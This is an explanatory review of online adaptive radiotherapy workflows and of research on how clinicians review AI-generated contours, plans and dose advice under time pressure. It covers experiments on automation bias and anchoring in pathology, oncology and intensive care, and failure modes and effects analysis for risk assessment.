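# How clinicians review machine-generated treatment plans under time pressure

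## How a treatment plan is remade while the patient waits

Online adaptive radiotherapy is a cancer treatment in which staff make a new radiation plan at each visit, using a scan taken minutes earlier, while the patient lies on the treatment couch. Conventional radiotherapy uses a single plan, made days or weeks in advance, for the whole course. The adaptive method depends on software that outlines organs and computes radiation dose much faster than people can. Staff then have minutes to review what the software has produced and decide whether to treat with it.

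### The plan, the contours and the margin

A radiotherapy plan is a set of instructions for a linear accelerator, the machine that produces the beam. It sets the angles at which the beam enters the body, the dose rate, and the movements of the multileaf collimator, a bank of thin metal leaves that slide to shape the beam. *Towards Human-Centric Intelligent Treatment Planning for Radiation Therapy* (Jafar and Jia, 2025) describes how clinics usually produce a plan. A physician prescribes a dose for the tumour and tolerance doses for the healthy tissue around it. A planner turns these into numerical objectives, runs planning software to search for machine settings that meet them, then adjusts the objectives and searches again. The physician then judges whether the plan suits the patient, and a medical physicist reviews its technical aspects. This process takes hours, or days for complex cases.

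The whole plan depends on contours, the outlines of organs and targets on a scan. The clinical target volume (CTV) is the tissue that contains or may contain tumour. Planners add a safety margin around it for movement and error, which gives the planning target volume (PTV). An organ at risk is a healthy organ whose dose has to stay low. A wide margin keeps the tumour in the beam when it moves, but it also irradiates more of the organs next to it.

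*Failure modes and effects analysis for clinical implementation of online adaptive radiotherapy* (Balaji, Wegener and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes in anatomy between treatment sessions, or fractions, from changes within one. Tumours shrink over weeks, the bladder and bowel fill differently from day to day, and breathing shifts organs in seconds. In rectal cancer the daily changes are large. *Feasibility of Conebeam CT-based online adaptive radiotherapy for neoadjuvant treatment* (de Jong, Visser and colleagues, 2021) reports that a single plan for the whole course needs a margin of up to 25 mm in front of the upper mesorectum, the fatty tissue around the rectum, for the clinical target volume to receive at least 95% of the prescribed dose in 90% of patients. By remaking the plan at each of five fractions, the researchers cut the margin to 5 mm, and to 8 mm at the upper and lower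 ends, where they expected the target to be hard to see on the daily scan.

Smaller margins benefit the bladder and small bowel, but they make the treatment depend more on someone noticing that day's contour errors. A 25 mm margin can absorb a contour error of a centimetre, which is too large for a 5 mm margin.

### One session on the Ethos system

Varian's Ethos is a ring-shaped accelerator with a built-in X-ray scanner that produces cone-beam CT, a three-dimensional image of the patient in the treatment position. *Clinical Workflow of Cone Beam Computer Tomography-Based Daily Online Adaptive Radiotherapy* lists four decisions the clinician makes in a session: whether to accept the scan, the outlines of nearby organs, and the outline of the target, and which plan to use. De Jong's team at Amsterdam UMC documented the whole sequence for its first twelve patients with rectal cancer, covering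 60 treatment sessions.

The team prepares a reference plan before the first fraction, when no patient is waiting. An oncologist outlines the target on a planning CT scan, a second oncologist reviews it, and the team loads a ranked list of clinical goals for the dose. The software generates several plans, and the oncologist picks one as the reference. Staff then deliver it to a phantom, a test object with radiation detectors, and compare the measured dose with the calculated dose. Each daily plan inherits the reference plan's goals and beam angles, so a wrong goal can recur at every fraction.

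On the day of treatment, therapists position the patient and take the cone-beam CT. They see the image, including any streaks from moving bowel gas, and judge whether it is good enough to go on. Meanwhile, the software warps the planning CT onto the day's scan, a technique called deformable registration, to make a synthetic CT that combines the day's anatomy with the tissue densities of the planning scan. *CBCT-based online adaptive radiotherapy of the bladder* notes that Ethos hides this synthetic image from the operator and uses it only to calculate dose. Staff therefore notice its errors indirectly. In one Amsterdam patient, the synthetic CT misplaced bone slightly in three of five fractions, and staff had to redraw much of the target in front of the sacrum. In another, the body outline was wrong in every fraction, and the team left it uncorrected because they expected little effect on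 the dose. The scanner has improved since then. *Dosimetric Validation of Ethos Online Adaptive Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* describes Ethos 2.1, whose HyperSight imaging provides calibrated density values and corrects artefacts.

Next the software uses a neural network to draw a few organs close to the target. Varian calls them influencers, because their contours guide the transfer of the target to the day's scan. They are the bladder and rectum in the Amsterdam patients; *A head and neck treatment planning strategy* uses the parotid glands, the jaw and the spinal canal. The reviewer sees the contours laid over the scan and has to correct or accept them. A missed error can misplace the target, for example when the bladder contour stops short of the real bladder wall. The reviewer may also need to change a contour that matches the scan. In *Ultra-Hypofractionated Prostate Radiotherapy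 With Online Adaptive Technique*, Ethos drew the whole of the seminal vesicles by default, but the oncologist wanted only the part nearest the prostate.

The software then combines the influencers with the deformation it has already computed to carry the target over from the planning CT. Clinics can limit how far they rely on the deformation. *ROAR-A*, the protocol of a trial in anal cancer, lets some targets deform and moves others across as rigid shapes, depending on the quality of the automatic contours. The software then generates the PTV from the CTV. In *CBCT-Based Online Adaptive, Ultra-Hypofractionated Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer*, it adds a margin of 3 mm at the back and 5 mm elsewhere, and nobody edits the PTV by hand, so a reviewer who wants to change the treated area has to change the CTV. In Amsterdam, the oncologist and two therapists looked at all this on one monitor,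 with a checklist to keep the discussion in order, and altered the target in half of the fractions.

Ethos starts computing the plans as soon as it displays the proposed target. If the reviewers correct the target, the computation starts again. Correcting the target therefore takes longer than accepting it, by the time spent editing plus the computing time lost, and this difference bears on how people review.

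The software produces two plans. The scheduled plan applies the original plan to the day's anatomy, with the couch shifted to line up the target. The adapted plan keeps the original beam angles, but the software re-optimizes the leaf positions and the monitor units, which measure beam output. Staff see each plan's predicted dose and clinical goals, then choose one. In Amsterdam, the team wanted at least 99% of the PTV to receive at least 95% of the prescribed dose. The scheduled plan fell short of this in 55 of 60 fractions and the adapted plan in 3, and the team chose the adapted plan every time.

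In this comparison, however, the software scores both plans against the contours that the staff have just approved, so a good score is not evidence that the contours are right. If the target contour is wrong, the adapted plan will cover the wrong shape very well and will probably score better than the scheduled plan on the list of goals.

A separate program, Mobius3D, then recalculates the dose of the chosen plan. De Jong and colleagues required at least 90% of points to pass a gamma test, which allows for small differences in both dose and position. For each point, the test compares the planned dose with the recalculated dose at nearby locations. At each location, it divides the dose difference by 3% and the distance by 3 mm, then takes the square root of the sum of their squares. The point passes if the smallest result is below 1. Every plan passed the recalculation, and no plan's monitor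 units differed from the reference plan's by more than 15%. At this step, staff see a pass rate and two monitor-unit totals, which can reveal a faulty calculation but not a misplaced target.

The calculation replaces the measurement a physicist would ordinarily make by delivering the plan to a phantom before treatment. The phantom has to lie where the patient is lying, and in *Online Adaptive Radiation Therapy*, Lamb, Cao and colleagues (2017), who introduced the method at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), rule this out because moving the patient off the couch could rearrange the organs, and the plan fits only the arrangement on the scan. They acknowledge that their second calculation used a machine model equivalent to the planning system's and that the same team had written both programs, so a mistake in one was likely to recur in the other. They therefore measured a standard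 plan on a phantom every week. They also delivered their first 20 adapted fractions to a phantom after treatment, with typical pass rates above 95%. These results are reassuring about the machine and the method, but the checks could not have stopped a faulty plan on the day of treatment.

While Mobius3D runs, the Amsterdam therapists take a second cone-beam scan at half the exposure. They align it with the first using the bones, move the couch if the difference exceeds 1 mm, and check whether the target still lies inside the PTV. They then turn the beam on for about four minutes. Afterwards, they take a third scan and repeat the check.

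### Machines with magnetic resonance imaging

Other machines combine the accelerator with an MRI scanner, which shows soft tissue more clearly than cone-beam CT and adds no radiation. The published risk analyses that Balaji and colleagues collected cover two of these machines, the ViewRay MRIdian and the Elekta Unity. *MR-Guided Adaptive Radiotherapy in Lung Cancer* (Couñago, 2026) also lists real-time assessment of motion as an advantage, which matters for a tumour that moves with each breath.

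On the Unity, staff choose between two workflows. Adapt-to-position rigidly aligns the day's image with the planning image and moves the plan to match, without redrawing any contours. A reviewer who approves the alignment also accepts the assumption that the organs have shifted without changing shape much. Adapt-to-shape requires new contours on the day's image and a new plan, and the reviewer must approve both. It takes longer but can handle organs that have deformed. The scheduled plan on Ethos resembles adapt-to-position, but Ethos still redraws the contours, so staff can see what the old plan would do to the day's anatomy.

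The UCLA team, working on the MRIdian, decided whether to adapt the plan before replanning. The software first showed the dose that the original plan would give that day. In most cases the attending physician had specified in advance that the team should adapt if more than 0.5 cubic centimetres of small bowel or stomach would receive 35 Gy (gray, the unit of absorbed dose). This left fewer judgements to a covering physician who had little time and might not know the patient. For the same reason, the software transferred the outline of the visible tumour to that day's scan without changing its shape, and the physician edited it where necessary. Staff contoured organs only in the slices around the target, plus a centimetre above and below, and left boundaries rough where the dose was too low to matter.

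Even when the contours were sound, the new plan could surprise clinicians. In one patient with pancreatic cancer, the optimiser sent a beam through the kidney because the bowel had moved. The original plan had spared the kidney even though nobody had given it a weight in the optimisation.

### Why more review is not automatically safer

A treatment plan is based on a scan, but the patient's body keeps changing while clinicians review the plan. De Jong and colleagues excluded patients who could not lie still for 30 minutes, but their log of unplanned events still includes problems with bladder filling and gas. They interrupted one fraction after the first scan because the patient's bladder was already so full that the patient would probably have needed to empty it before the end. In another fraction, a large pocket of gas moved between the first and second scans and spoiled the coverage of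 the target, so the team restarted the procedure. A smaller movement of gas in a third fraction required only a shift of the couch.

An extra minute spent reviewing the contours lowers the chance that a mistake reaches the patient, but raises the chance that the contours no longer match the patient's anatomy. It makes the session safer only while the first effect is larger. That will depend on the organ, since delay matters more near a filling bladder than near bone. Balaji and colleagues point out that pronounced changes in anatomy also make the adaptation longer and more complex, so the fractions that most need careful review may be the ones in which delay does the most harm.

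The second scan eases the conflict because it reveals movement before the beam goes on, but if the check fails, the team may have to start again with a patient who has already been lying there for about 20 minutes. In the Amsterdam results, the target was still inside the PTV on every scan after treatment, as far as staff could judge by eye, which suggests that the danger is limited. However, those twelve patients spent an average of 26 minutes on the couch, so the results are weak evidence about sessions twice as long.

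### How fast automatic planning has become

In October 2025, Jafar and Jia still called planning within minutes a daunting task under current practice, but computing time is falling quickly. Arberet, Gao and colleagues at Siemens Healthineers, which owns Varian, report in *AI End-to-End Radiation Treatment Planning Under One Second* (2026) that their system turns a CT scan and contours into a complete prostate plan in less than a second on one graphics processor. Earlier learning-based methods that use the planning software for refinement need 80 to 100 seconds.

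The team compared its plans with those of Varian's Eclipse planning software on 62 cases. One measure was the homogeneity index, (D2% − D98%)/D50%, where Dx% is the dose that at least x% of the target receives. A lower value means a more even dose. The new plans met the requirement to come within 0.01 of Eclipse on this index and within 1.5 Gy on the other dose measures. The near-maximum dose to the bladder averaged 37.0 Gy in the new plans and 35.8 Gy in Eclipse's. The comparison covered only prostate cases without lymph nodes and plans with a single sweep of the beam.

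*Learning the Dose Manifold* (2026) describes a system with a median planning time of 15.2 minutes. Blinded experts accepted 14 of its 15 plans without edits, but only 1 of 15 plans that a clinic had delivered. The second figure reflects disagreement among experts as well as plan quality, because a plan counted as acceptable only if all its reviewers agreed, and they seldom agreed about the human plans. Asharq Al-Awsat's *الذكاء الاصطناعي وتخطيط علاج السرطان... من ساعات إلى دقائق* reports on a lung cancer study published in *Practical Radiation Oncology* on 16 September 2026. The study's software cut planning from two or three hours to about eight minutes for 33 patients. Three blinded doctors found 87.9% of the plans acceptable without changes, which leaves roughly one in eight for a reviewer to catch. ICT&health's *AI versnelt planning bestralingstherapie wereldwijd* reports that software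 did both the contouring and the planning in just over an hour in the ARCHERY trial, which had more than 1,000 patients in India, South Africa, Jordan and Malaysia.

These times are for planning before treatment and do not transfer directly to an adaptive session, but they do suggest where the minutes will go. In Amsterdam, computing the two plans took 8 of the 20 minutes between the first scan and the second, while the contours took 4 minutes for the influencers and another 4 to 9 for the target. If a one-second planner replaced that computation, people looking at contours would take up most of the remaining time, and that work has no comparable shortcut. *Auto-Segmentation and Auto-Planning in Automated Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* reports that an early-career doctor needs about 10 minutes to correct automatic pelvic contours. It also found no difference in dose between plans from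 edited and unedited organs at risk, so some of those minutes may make very little difference. That finding does not extend to the target, where the margin is thin.

### Automation bias, anchoring and alert fatigue

Psychologists and safety researchers have names for three ways in which such a review can fail even though a competent person carries it out.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence or one's own correct judgement. Suppose Ethos includes a loop of neighbouring bowel in its contour of the rectum. The therapist sees that the shape is odd, remembers that the contours have been right all week, and accepts this one. Balaji and colleagues list failure to notice incorrect automatic contours among the oversights that clinics fear. Automation bias is one possible cause, but haste or a poor image could produce the same lapse.

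Anchoring is the tendency to adjust too little from a starting value. An oncologist might notice that the automatic edge of the CTV lies too far in. On a blank scan she would have drawn it 8 mm further out, but starting from the automatic line she moves it only 4 mm. The contour is recorded as reviewed and corrected, yet the remaining 4 mm error uses up most of a 5 mm margin. Drawing the contour from scratch removes the anchor but takes longer. The UCLA staff often did this for the stomach, although their reason was that the software handled large changes in the organ's size poorly.

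Alert fatigue is the decline in response to warnings when many of them are false or unimportant. The UCLA clinic's software compares the volume of each day's target with the original, and a physicist investigates if the ratio falls outside 0.9 to 1.1. Physicians there sometimes changed the target on purpose, and a deliberate change can trigger the warning just as an accidental one can. A physicist who has confirmed twenty intended changes in a row might approve the next one without asking, though Lamb and colleagues report no such lapse.

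## What time pressure does to clinical judgement of machine advice

A clinician who is short of time may look at less of the evidence and give more weight to the machine's suggestion. If the suggestion is wrong, her decision may be less accurate. For example, if a machine-generated contour of the rectum wrongly includes a loop of bowel, a hurried therapist might scroll through fewer slices, accept an edge he would normally question, or move the edge only slightly and leave most of the error in place.

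Search, reliance and error each need a separate measurement. Eye tracking can show how much someone searches. Researchers can measure reliance by how far a person's answer moves towards the advice, but they need a record of what the person thought beforehand. To measure the size of an error, they need a correct answer for comparison. Reliance can increase without making errors larger, since extra reliance does no harm while the advice is good.

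Automation bias varies in frequency (how often wrong advice overturns a sound judgement) and in severity (how wrong the result is when that happens). Time pressure could change either one without changing the other.

### Estimating tumour cells against a clock

Pathology allows a cleaner test than contouring because the answer can be a single number. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what share of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation when the sample contains too little tumour DNA. The threshold for direct DNA sequencing is 25%. Pathologists usually make the estimate quickly and by eye, and they often disagree. Some earlier experiments outside medicine had found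 that people depend more on automation under time pressure, while others had found that they depend on it less.

Participants judged the same 20 images twice, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), which analyses the same experiment, reports that the image blurred after three quarters of the time had passed. Participants could still enter an answer after the countdown ended, so it limited their time to view the image more than their time to decide.

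The advice came from a real cell detector that the team had trained on breast cancer images. It was highly accurate on about half of the study images and made large errors on the rest, with some estimates too high and others too low.

AI support improved accuracy overall, and the improvement was statistically significant. Without it, the average error was 13.6 percentage points when participants had no time limit and 15.3 when they did. With it, the average errors were 11.7 and 12.2. The main effect of time pressure was not significant (p = 0.19), and neither was its interaction with AI support (p = 0.46), so the experiment gives no good evidence that AI support changed how much time pressure affected accuracy. A separate test of the unaided round found a loss of accuracy under time pressure (p = 0.045), but it was a one-tailed test, which can detect a change in only one direction. A two-tailed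 test would have given a p-value of about 0.09.

### How often wrong advice won, and how far off it led

The team counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. They counted a case as automation bias only if the first estimate was correct, the AI estimate was on the wrong side, and the second estimate was also on the wrong side.

Participants crossed the threshold to side with the AI in 67 of the 560 AI-supported assessments. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a correct answer in 38. The reported rate of about 7% comes from those 38 cases, of which 19 occurred in the 280 assessments without time pressure and 19 in the 280 with it.

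The even split does not rule out a difference. If the assessments are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +4 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a rise from 7% to 10%.

The 7% figure understates the chance that a pathologist will follow wrong advice, because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right and this kind of automation bias could not occur. The rate should be based only on assessments that combined a correct first estimate with wrong advice, but the team does not report how many there were. If wrong advice came only from the half of the images on which the detector did badly, it reached at most 280 assessments, so a rough minimum is 38 out of 280, or about 14%. The true rate would then be higher, because in some of those 280 the first estimate was probably wrong already, or the AI miscounted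 but stayed on the correct side of 25%.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up analysis of the same data, identifies 234 assessments in which the AI was further from the truth than the participant's first estimate. That number cannot serve as the denominator either, because the AI's estimate can be further from the truth and still fall on the correct side of the threshold. The team has released the participants' answers, so it should be possible to calculate the exact rate. Until someone does, the 6% to 11% the team cites from a review of other medical fields is a poor comparison, because such rates depend on how often each study's advice was wrong.

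However, the 38 reversals may overstate the AI's influence. People who judge a difficult image twice, two weeks apart, sometimes change their minds without any advice, and the experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI to measure how often this happens.

The average error was larger under time pressure. The final estimate missed the true value by an average of 19.4 percentage points in the 19 cases without a clock and 27.8 points in the 19 cases with one. The team didn't run a significance test on these averages because there were so few cases. The errors varied widely, with standard deviations of 17.4 and 20.7 points, and a rough calculation from those figures gives a range of −4 to 21 points for the difference. It is therefore plausible that time pressure makes errors larger, but confirming it would take a bigger experiment.

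The counting rule helps explain how the frequency of automation bias could stay level while errors grew. Suppose the true share is 40% and a pathologist first estimates 35%. Wrong advice might lead her to lower her estimate to 24% or to 10%. Either change counts as one case, but the second leaves an error nearly twice as large. If the true share were 70%, wrong advice could lower an estimate from 70% to 45% without being counted as automation bias.

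### Whether the clock increased reliance

To measure reliance, the team compared how far each participant had moved with how far the final answer still was from the advice:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

A participant who keeps their first estimate scores 0, and one who fully adopts the AI's estimate scores 1. Someone who first says 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% scores 0.5. The average score rose from 0.49 without time pressure to 0.55 with it, which was statistically significant. In the 38 cases of automation bias, it rose from 0.58 to 0.65, though the team did not test that difference.

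The 2026 analysis examined anchoring by modelling each final estimate as a weighted sum of the pathologist's first estimate and the AI's. In the untimed cases, the first estimate had a weight of 0.57 and the AI's 0.41. In the timed cases, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. An AI estimate 10 points higher was therefore associated with a final estimate about 4 points higher in the untimed cases and about 5 points higher in the timed ones. Rosbach and colleagues also found that pathologists gave the AI's estimate less weight when it was worse than their own (0.30) than when it was better (0.74), but did not disregard it.

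Greater reliance on the AI could reasonably explain these results, but so could noise, which is probably greater in hurried estimates. Noise makes the second answer differ from the first, and the reliance formula counts any change, whether or not it is toward the AI's figure. A noisy first estimate also predicts the second less well, and the AI's figure can gain some of the lost predictive weight simply because it also correlates with the true value. Here again, a group that judged the images twice without AI would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

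More experienced participants relied on the AI somewhat less. Participants reported their years in the field in one of four bands, and the reliance score was 0.06 lower for each band up. Those who felt more confident in their AI-assisted answers relied on the AI more, so a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that she has checked independently.

The count of automation bias also leaves out mistakes that the person and the machine share. In a paper on confirmation bias, Rosbach and colleagues examined cases in which both had erred in the same direction and their estimates were within 15 points of each other. In these cases, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.60 and the participant's own first estimate 0.25. When the AI's figure was further away, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47 respectively. Participants were also more confident when the AI agreed with their mistake (3.87 against 3.24 on a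 five-point scale). Time pressure slightly weakened the link between agreement and acceptance, perhaps because hurried people took the advice whether or not it matched their own view. Reviewers in radiotherapy could also accept a shared mistake if a streak on the scan misleads both them and the software.

The countdown forced all participants to search for less time. Nobody recorded where they looked, so the experiment cannot show whether the AI's presence made them search even less.

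### Advice on radiotherapy dose

Radiation oncologists have taken part in a similar experiment, though without a time limit. In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025) studied response-adaptive radiotherapy, which differs from online adaptation in that doctors change the dose partway through a course according to how the patient has responded. Thirteen physicians and residents at two American cancer centres reviewed past patients with lung or liver cancer, and four of them reviewed both groups. They made 144 decisions, 72 for each disease.

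For each patient, the doctor chose a dose per fraction for the rest of the treatment. A program called ARCliDS then displayed its recommended dose, along with the predicted chances of controlling the tumour and of causing complications, and the doctor chose again.

Doctors changed their decision in 57% of the lung cases and 47% of the liver cases. They mostly moved towards the recommendation, and they made larger changes when it was further from their first choice. About three quarters of the changes in the lung cases raised the dose, while about three quarters in the liver cases lowered it. The paper suggests that the doctors were seeking better tumour control in the lung patients and fewer complications in the liver patients.

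Two of the nine lung reviewers changed nothing. One of them commented that several major trials had found no benefit from raising the dose in lung cancer. The same doctor was more open to advice on the liver and cut one patient's dose from 7 Gy to 4 Gy per fraction after ARCliDS recommended 4.2. Others used the predicted complication rates to choose their own dose instead of following the recommendation.

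Niraula and colleagues also report that doctors followed the advice more closely the more they trusted it, with correlations of 0.59 for lung and 0.70 for liver. Part of this correlation is built into the measure, because two of the five points on the trust scale were for agreeing with the recommended dose.

It is unclear whether the advice improved the decisions. Doctors agreed with one another more after seeing it. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the figure for individual doctors rose from 0.10 to 0.20 in lung cancer and from 0.12 to 0.20 in liver cancer. But doctors would also agree more if they all followed the same bad advice. Nobody knew the right dose for these patients, so the study scored each changed decision by multiplying the predicted chance of tumour control by the predicted chance of avoiding complications. The mean gain was tiny, about 0.001 for lung and 0.006 for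 liver on a scale from 0 to 1, and the predictions came from the same software that had given the advice.

The experiment measured reliance but not harm. The researchers planted no faulty recommendations, and the doctors worked in their own time and could stop and come back later. The researchers found no evidence of over-reliance, but the experiment was unlikely to detect any without advice known to be wrong. They propose testing faulty advice and time limits in later experiments.

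### Unsafe advice in intensive care

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation that included AI advice known to be wrong. In it, 38 doctors worked in a mock ward with a patient mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The simulated patients had sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The doctors had to set the doses of intravenous fluid and of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. Giving far too much or too little of either can kill the patient.

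Each doctor saw six patients. For each patient, the doctor did an examination, chose the doses, saw a recommendation, then chose again. Doctors also said whether they would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. Four of the recommendations were safe. The other two were seeded errors, extreme overdoses or underdoses planted to test whether the doctors would notice them. The researchers had written all the recommendations themselves, but the doctors believed they came from an AI system.

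Doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations (their sensitivity) and let through 71% of the 152 safe ones (their specificity). The abstract's higher figure of 92% for unsafe recommendations also counts cases where doctors asked for a senior opinion, on the assumption that a senior would most likely have rejected the advice. Doctors did not stop about 13 unsafe recommendations themselves, and they did not ask for help with about six of those.

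Doctors may have stopped some of the safe recommendations because they reasonably disagreed with them, since nobody knows the best doses in sepsis. Even so, unnecessary stops would matter in a clinic where each one takes minutes. If one recommendation in 20 were unsafe and doctors behaved as they did here, about seven out of every eight recommendations they stopped would be safe.

The 83% is probably too high. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that using extreme doses may have inflated it. A third of the recommendations were unsafe, and the doctors knew that nobody had yet tested the system prospectively, so they had reason to be wary. In half of the unsafe cases, the nurse then tried up to three times, following a script, to change the doctor's mind, but succeeded only 5% of the time.

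A doctor can reject an extreme dose recommended by a machine and still adjust their own dose towards it. The researchers measured how far each doctor moved from their first choice towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two, and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe recommendations.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, report where the 19 doctors with usable eye-tracking data looked. The AI screen drew an average of 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the extra attention went to the recommendation. The doctors did not look back at the monitor or chart more often after unsafe advice, although they could have checked the advice there.

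The screen also displayed four explanations with every recommendation:

- how much better the recommended dose scored than the alternatives
- the predicted effect on the patient's risk of death
- the patient data that had counted most
- the most influential cases from the system's training

The explanations received an average of 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, a difference too small to establish with 19 doctors. We don't know whether the explanations helped anyone reject a bad dose, because no doctor worked without them. The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 for usefulness on a scale from 0 to 4, but Nagendran and colleagues found no relation between how useful doctors thought each type of explanation was and how much they looked at it.

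The doctors in this experiment were not under time pressure. The researchers had allowed about seven minutes per patient, and the doctors with eye-tracking data took 5.4 minutes on average. The experiment can therefore show how often unhurried doctors catch dangerous advice and where they search, but not how haste would affect either. It does suggest that doctors with time to spare don't necessarily check more, although these doctors had studied the chart before the advice appeared and may have remembered what they needed.

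### With a patient on the couch

The participants in all three experiments formed their own judgement before they saw any advice, but an Ethos reviewer usually starts with the machine's contour already on the scan. There may then be no independent judgement for wrong advice to overturn, so the strict count of automation bias no longer applies. The reviewer is probably more vulnerable to wrong advice as a result. Even under time pressure, the pathologists gave their own first estimates slightly more weight than the AI's, whereas a reviewer who has drawn nothing has no estimate to weigh against the machine's. An experiment with bladder contours comes closer to this situation, and the wording of advice can also alter its effect.

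On Ethos, correcting the target while the patient is on the couch takes longer than accepting it. None of the three experiments made disagreement slower in this way. A pathologist, for example, could type 30% as quickly as 20%. Time pressure on Ethos therefore falls mainly on the decision to correct, which ought to push reviewers towards acceptance more strongly than a countdown that applies equally to every answer.

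Contour review also takes minutes, while the pathologists had ten seconds for each image. Rosbach and colleagues point out that even in pathology, real time pressure comes from the volume of work, not from a timer on each slide. When a patient is on the treatment couch, it comes from a filling bladder or the patient's discomfort. It would be unwise to use the 7%, or the rise from 19.4 to 27.8 points, as forecasts for contour review.

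The distinction between how often errors occur and how severe they are does apply here. Suppose haste leaves the number of accepted errors unchanged but makes them larger. With a 5 mm margin, a 3 mm error in the target contour may do little harm, but a 7 mm error may leave part of the tumour without the full dose. A clinic that counted only the faulty contours its reviewers accepted would see no change between quiet days and busy ones. To detect the difference, it would have to measure how far off each contour was, or the effect on the dose.

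Contour errors are also likely to be harder to spot than the extreme doses in the sepsis experiment, and doctors who were in no hurry still let about one in six of those through. But radiotherapy reviewers can check a contour directly against the image it is drawn on, whereas doctors in the mock ward had to turn from the AI screen to the chart or the patient. This makes checking easier on the slice in view, but doesn't help with slices that a hurried reviewer never opens.

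## Finding where review can fail before treatment starts

A clinic about to begin online adaptive treatment has no record of its own mistakes with it. Before the first session, its staff have to work out where a wrong contour or a poor plan could get past them, and which of those gaps to close first. Most published attempts use failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which radiotherapy adopted from industry. A few use systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe interactions between people and software that can occur even when nothing breaks. Both methods depend on the judgement of people who have little or no experience of the treatment yet.

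### How FMEA ranks failures

The team begins with a map of the treatment process, from the planning scan to the moment the beam goes on. For each step, it lists the ways in which the step could go wrong, called failure modes, and gives each one three scores, usually from 1 to 10. Occurrence is how often the failure is likely to happen. Severity is how much harm it would do if nobody caught it. Detectability runs backwards, so a high score means that the failure is likely to slip through. The product of the three is the risk priority number:

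risk priority number = occurrence × severity × detectability

The team starts with the highest-scoring failures, looks for ways to prevent or catch them, and then rescores them as if the new measures were in place.

In an invented example, the software draws the bladder too short and the reviewer accepts the contour. The team scores this mistake 5 for occurrence, 7 for severity and 6 for detectability, which multiply to 210. It then plans a second check, in which another therapist compares the contour with the scan. The team expects this check to make the mistake easier to catch, so it lowers the detectability score to 3 and the product falls to 105. This reduction is based only on the team's expectation, because nobody has yet seen a second therapist catch anything.

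People can rate the same possible failure very differently. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) describes an FMEA of conventional lung radiotherapy at an English cancer centre. The team members first scored 34 failure modes separately. For half of them, the scores differed by more than 5 points on at least one of the three scales. When the team met, they found that a single entry could cover both a rare, serious version of a failure and a common, mild one, and that the scores depended on which version each person had in mind.

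Contour errors are especially hard to score because they vary in size. The lung team gave a wrongly drawn target a product of 120 by assuming the most serious error, which a planner or checker would be most likely to notice. Gilmore and Rowbottom later rescored the entry for a subtler error, which would be less harmful but more common and harder to catch, and the product doubled to 240. A clinic that enters "wrong target contour" only once can therefore overlook the small errors that its reviewers are most likely to miss.

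### Why the product is not a probability

The scores are ranks, so a 6 is worse than a 3 but not necessarily twice as bad. On the scale that Gilmore and Rowbottom used, a detectability score of 7 stands for a higher percentage (a 10% chance that staff will miss the failure) than an occurrence score of 9 (a failure in 2% to 5% of cases).

In the bladder example, suppose a detectability score of 6 meant that reviewers missed 1 error in 20, and a score of 3 meant that they missed 1 in 200. The second check would then have cut missed errors by 90%, although the risk priority number only halved.

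To calculate how often a wrong contour reaches the patient, a clinic would have to measure how often the software draws the contour wrongly and how often reviewers miss the error, then multiply the two rates. If those rates were 1 in 50 and 1 in 10, one treatment fraction in 500 would go ahead with a wrong contour, though this figure doesn't account for how severe the errors are.

Multiplying the scores can also give rare but severe errors a low rank. The lung team scored treating the wrong patient 10 for severity, the maximum, but only 2 for occurrence and 2 for detectability. The product of 40 ranked it 31st out of 36. An alignment error of less than 5 mm scored 4 for severity, 9 for occurrence and 7 for detectability, and ranked fourth with 252. Gilmore and Rowbottom prefer a three-digit code that puts severity first. Only four failure modes made the top ten under both methods, so the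 clinic's first priorities depended largely on the formula.

### What the published analyses of adaptive treatment list

In August 2026, Balaji and colleagues published a systematic review of 11 failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) studies of online adaptive radiotherapy from eight institutions. Five of the studies concern Ethos. Together the studies list 300 failure modes, with 49.6% in the highest of three risk classes.

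Human or process factors play a part in 144 of the entries, contouring in 124, poor data in 35, and changes in the patient's anatomy in 15. Some entries fall into more than one category. Overlooking a wrong contour during review, for example, is both a human failure and a contouring failure. The high-risk entries include organs outlined badly under time pressure, a physician who takes over without knowing the patient, and staff who load the wrong plan after an interruption.

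The 49.6% is a share of the failures that teams listed, not of the treatments they gave. It also depends on who scored them. Clinics with little experience of adaptive treatment often rated a large share of failures as high risk, while established clinics tended to rate the same events as moderate or low. Two of the 11 studies had no scores, so one member of the review team supplied them and another checked them.

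A more serious limitation for judging review is that Balaji and colleagues based the classes on occurrence and severity but not detectability. A failure that staff would spot at once can therefore be in the same class as one they would almost never spot.

Not every analysis finds that adaptive treatment adds risk. Balaji and colleagues cite an Ethos study by Colbert and colleagues (2025) in which the median risk priority number fell when the clinic moved from conventional image-guided treatment to adaptive treatment. Repeated plan review and automated checks helped lower it. This result is also a change in risk scores.

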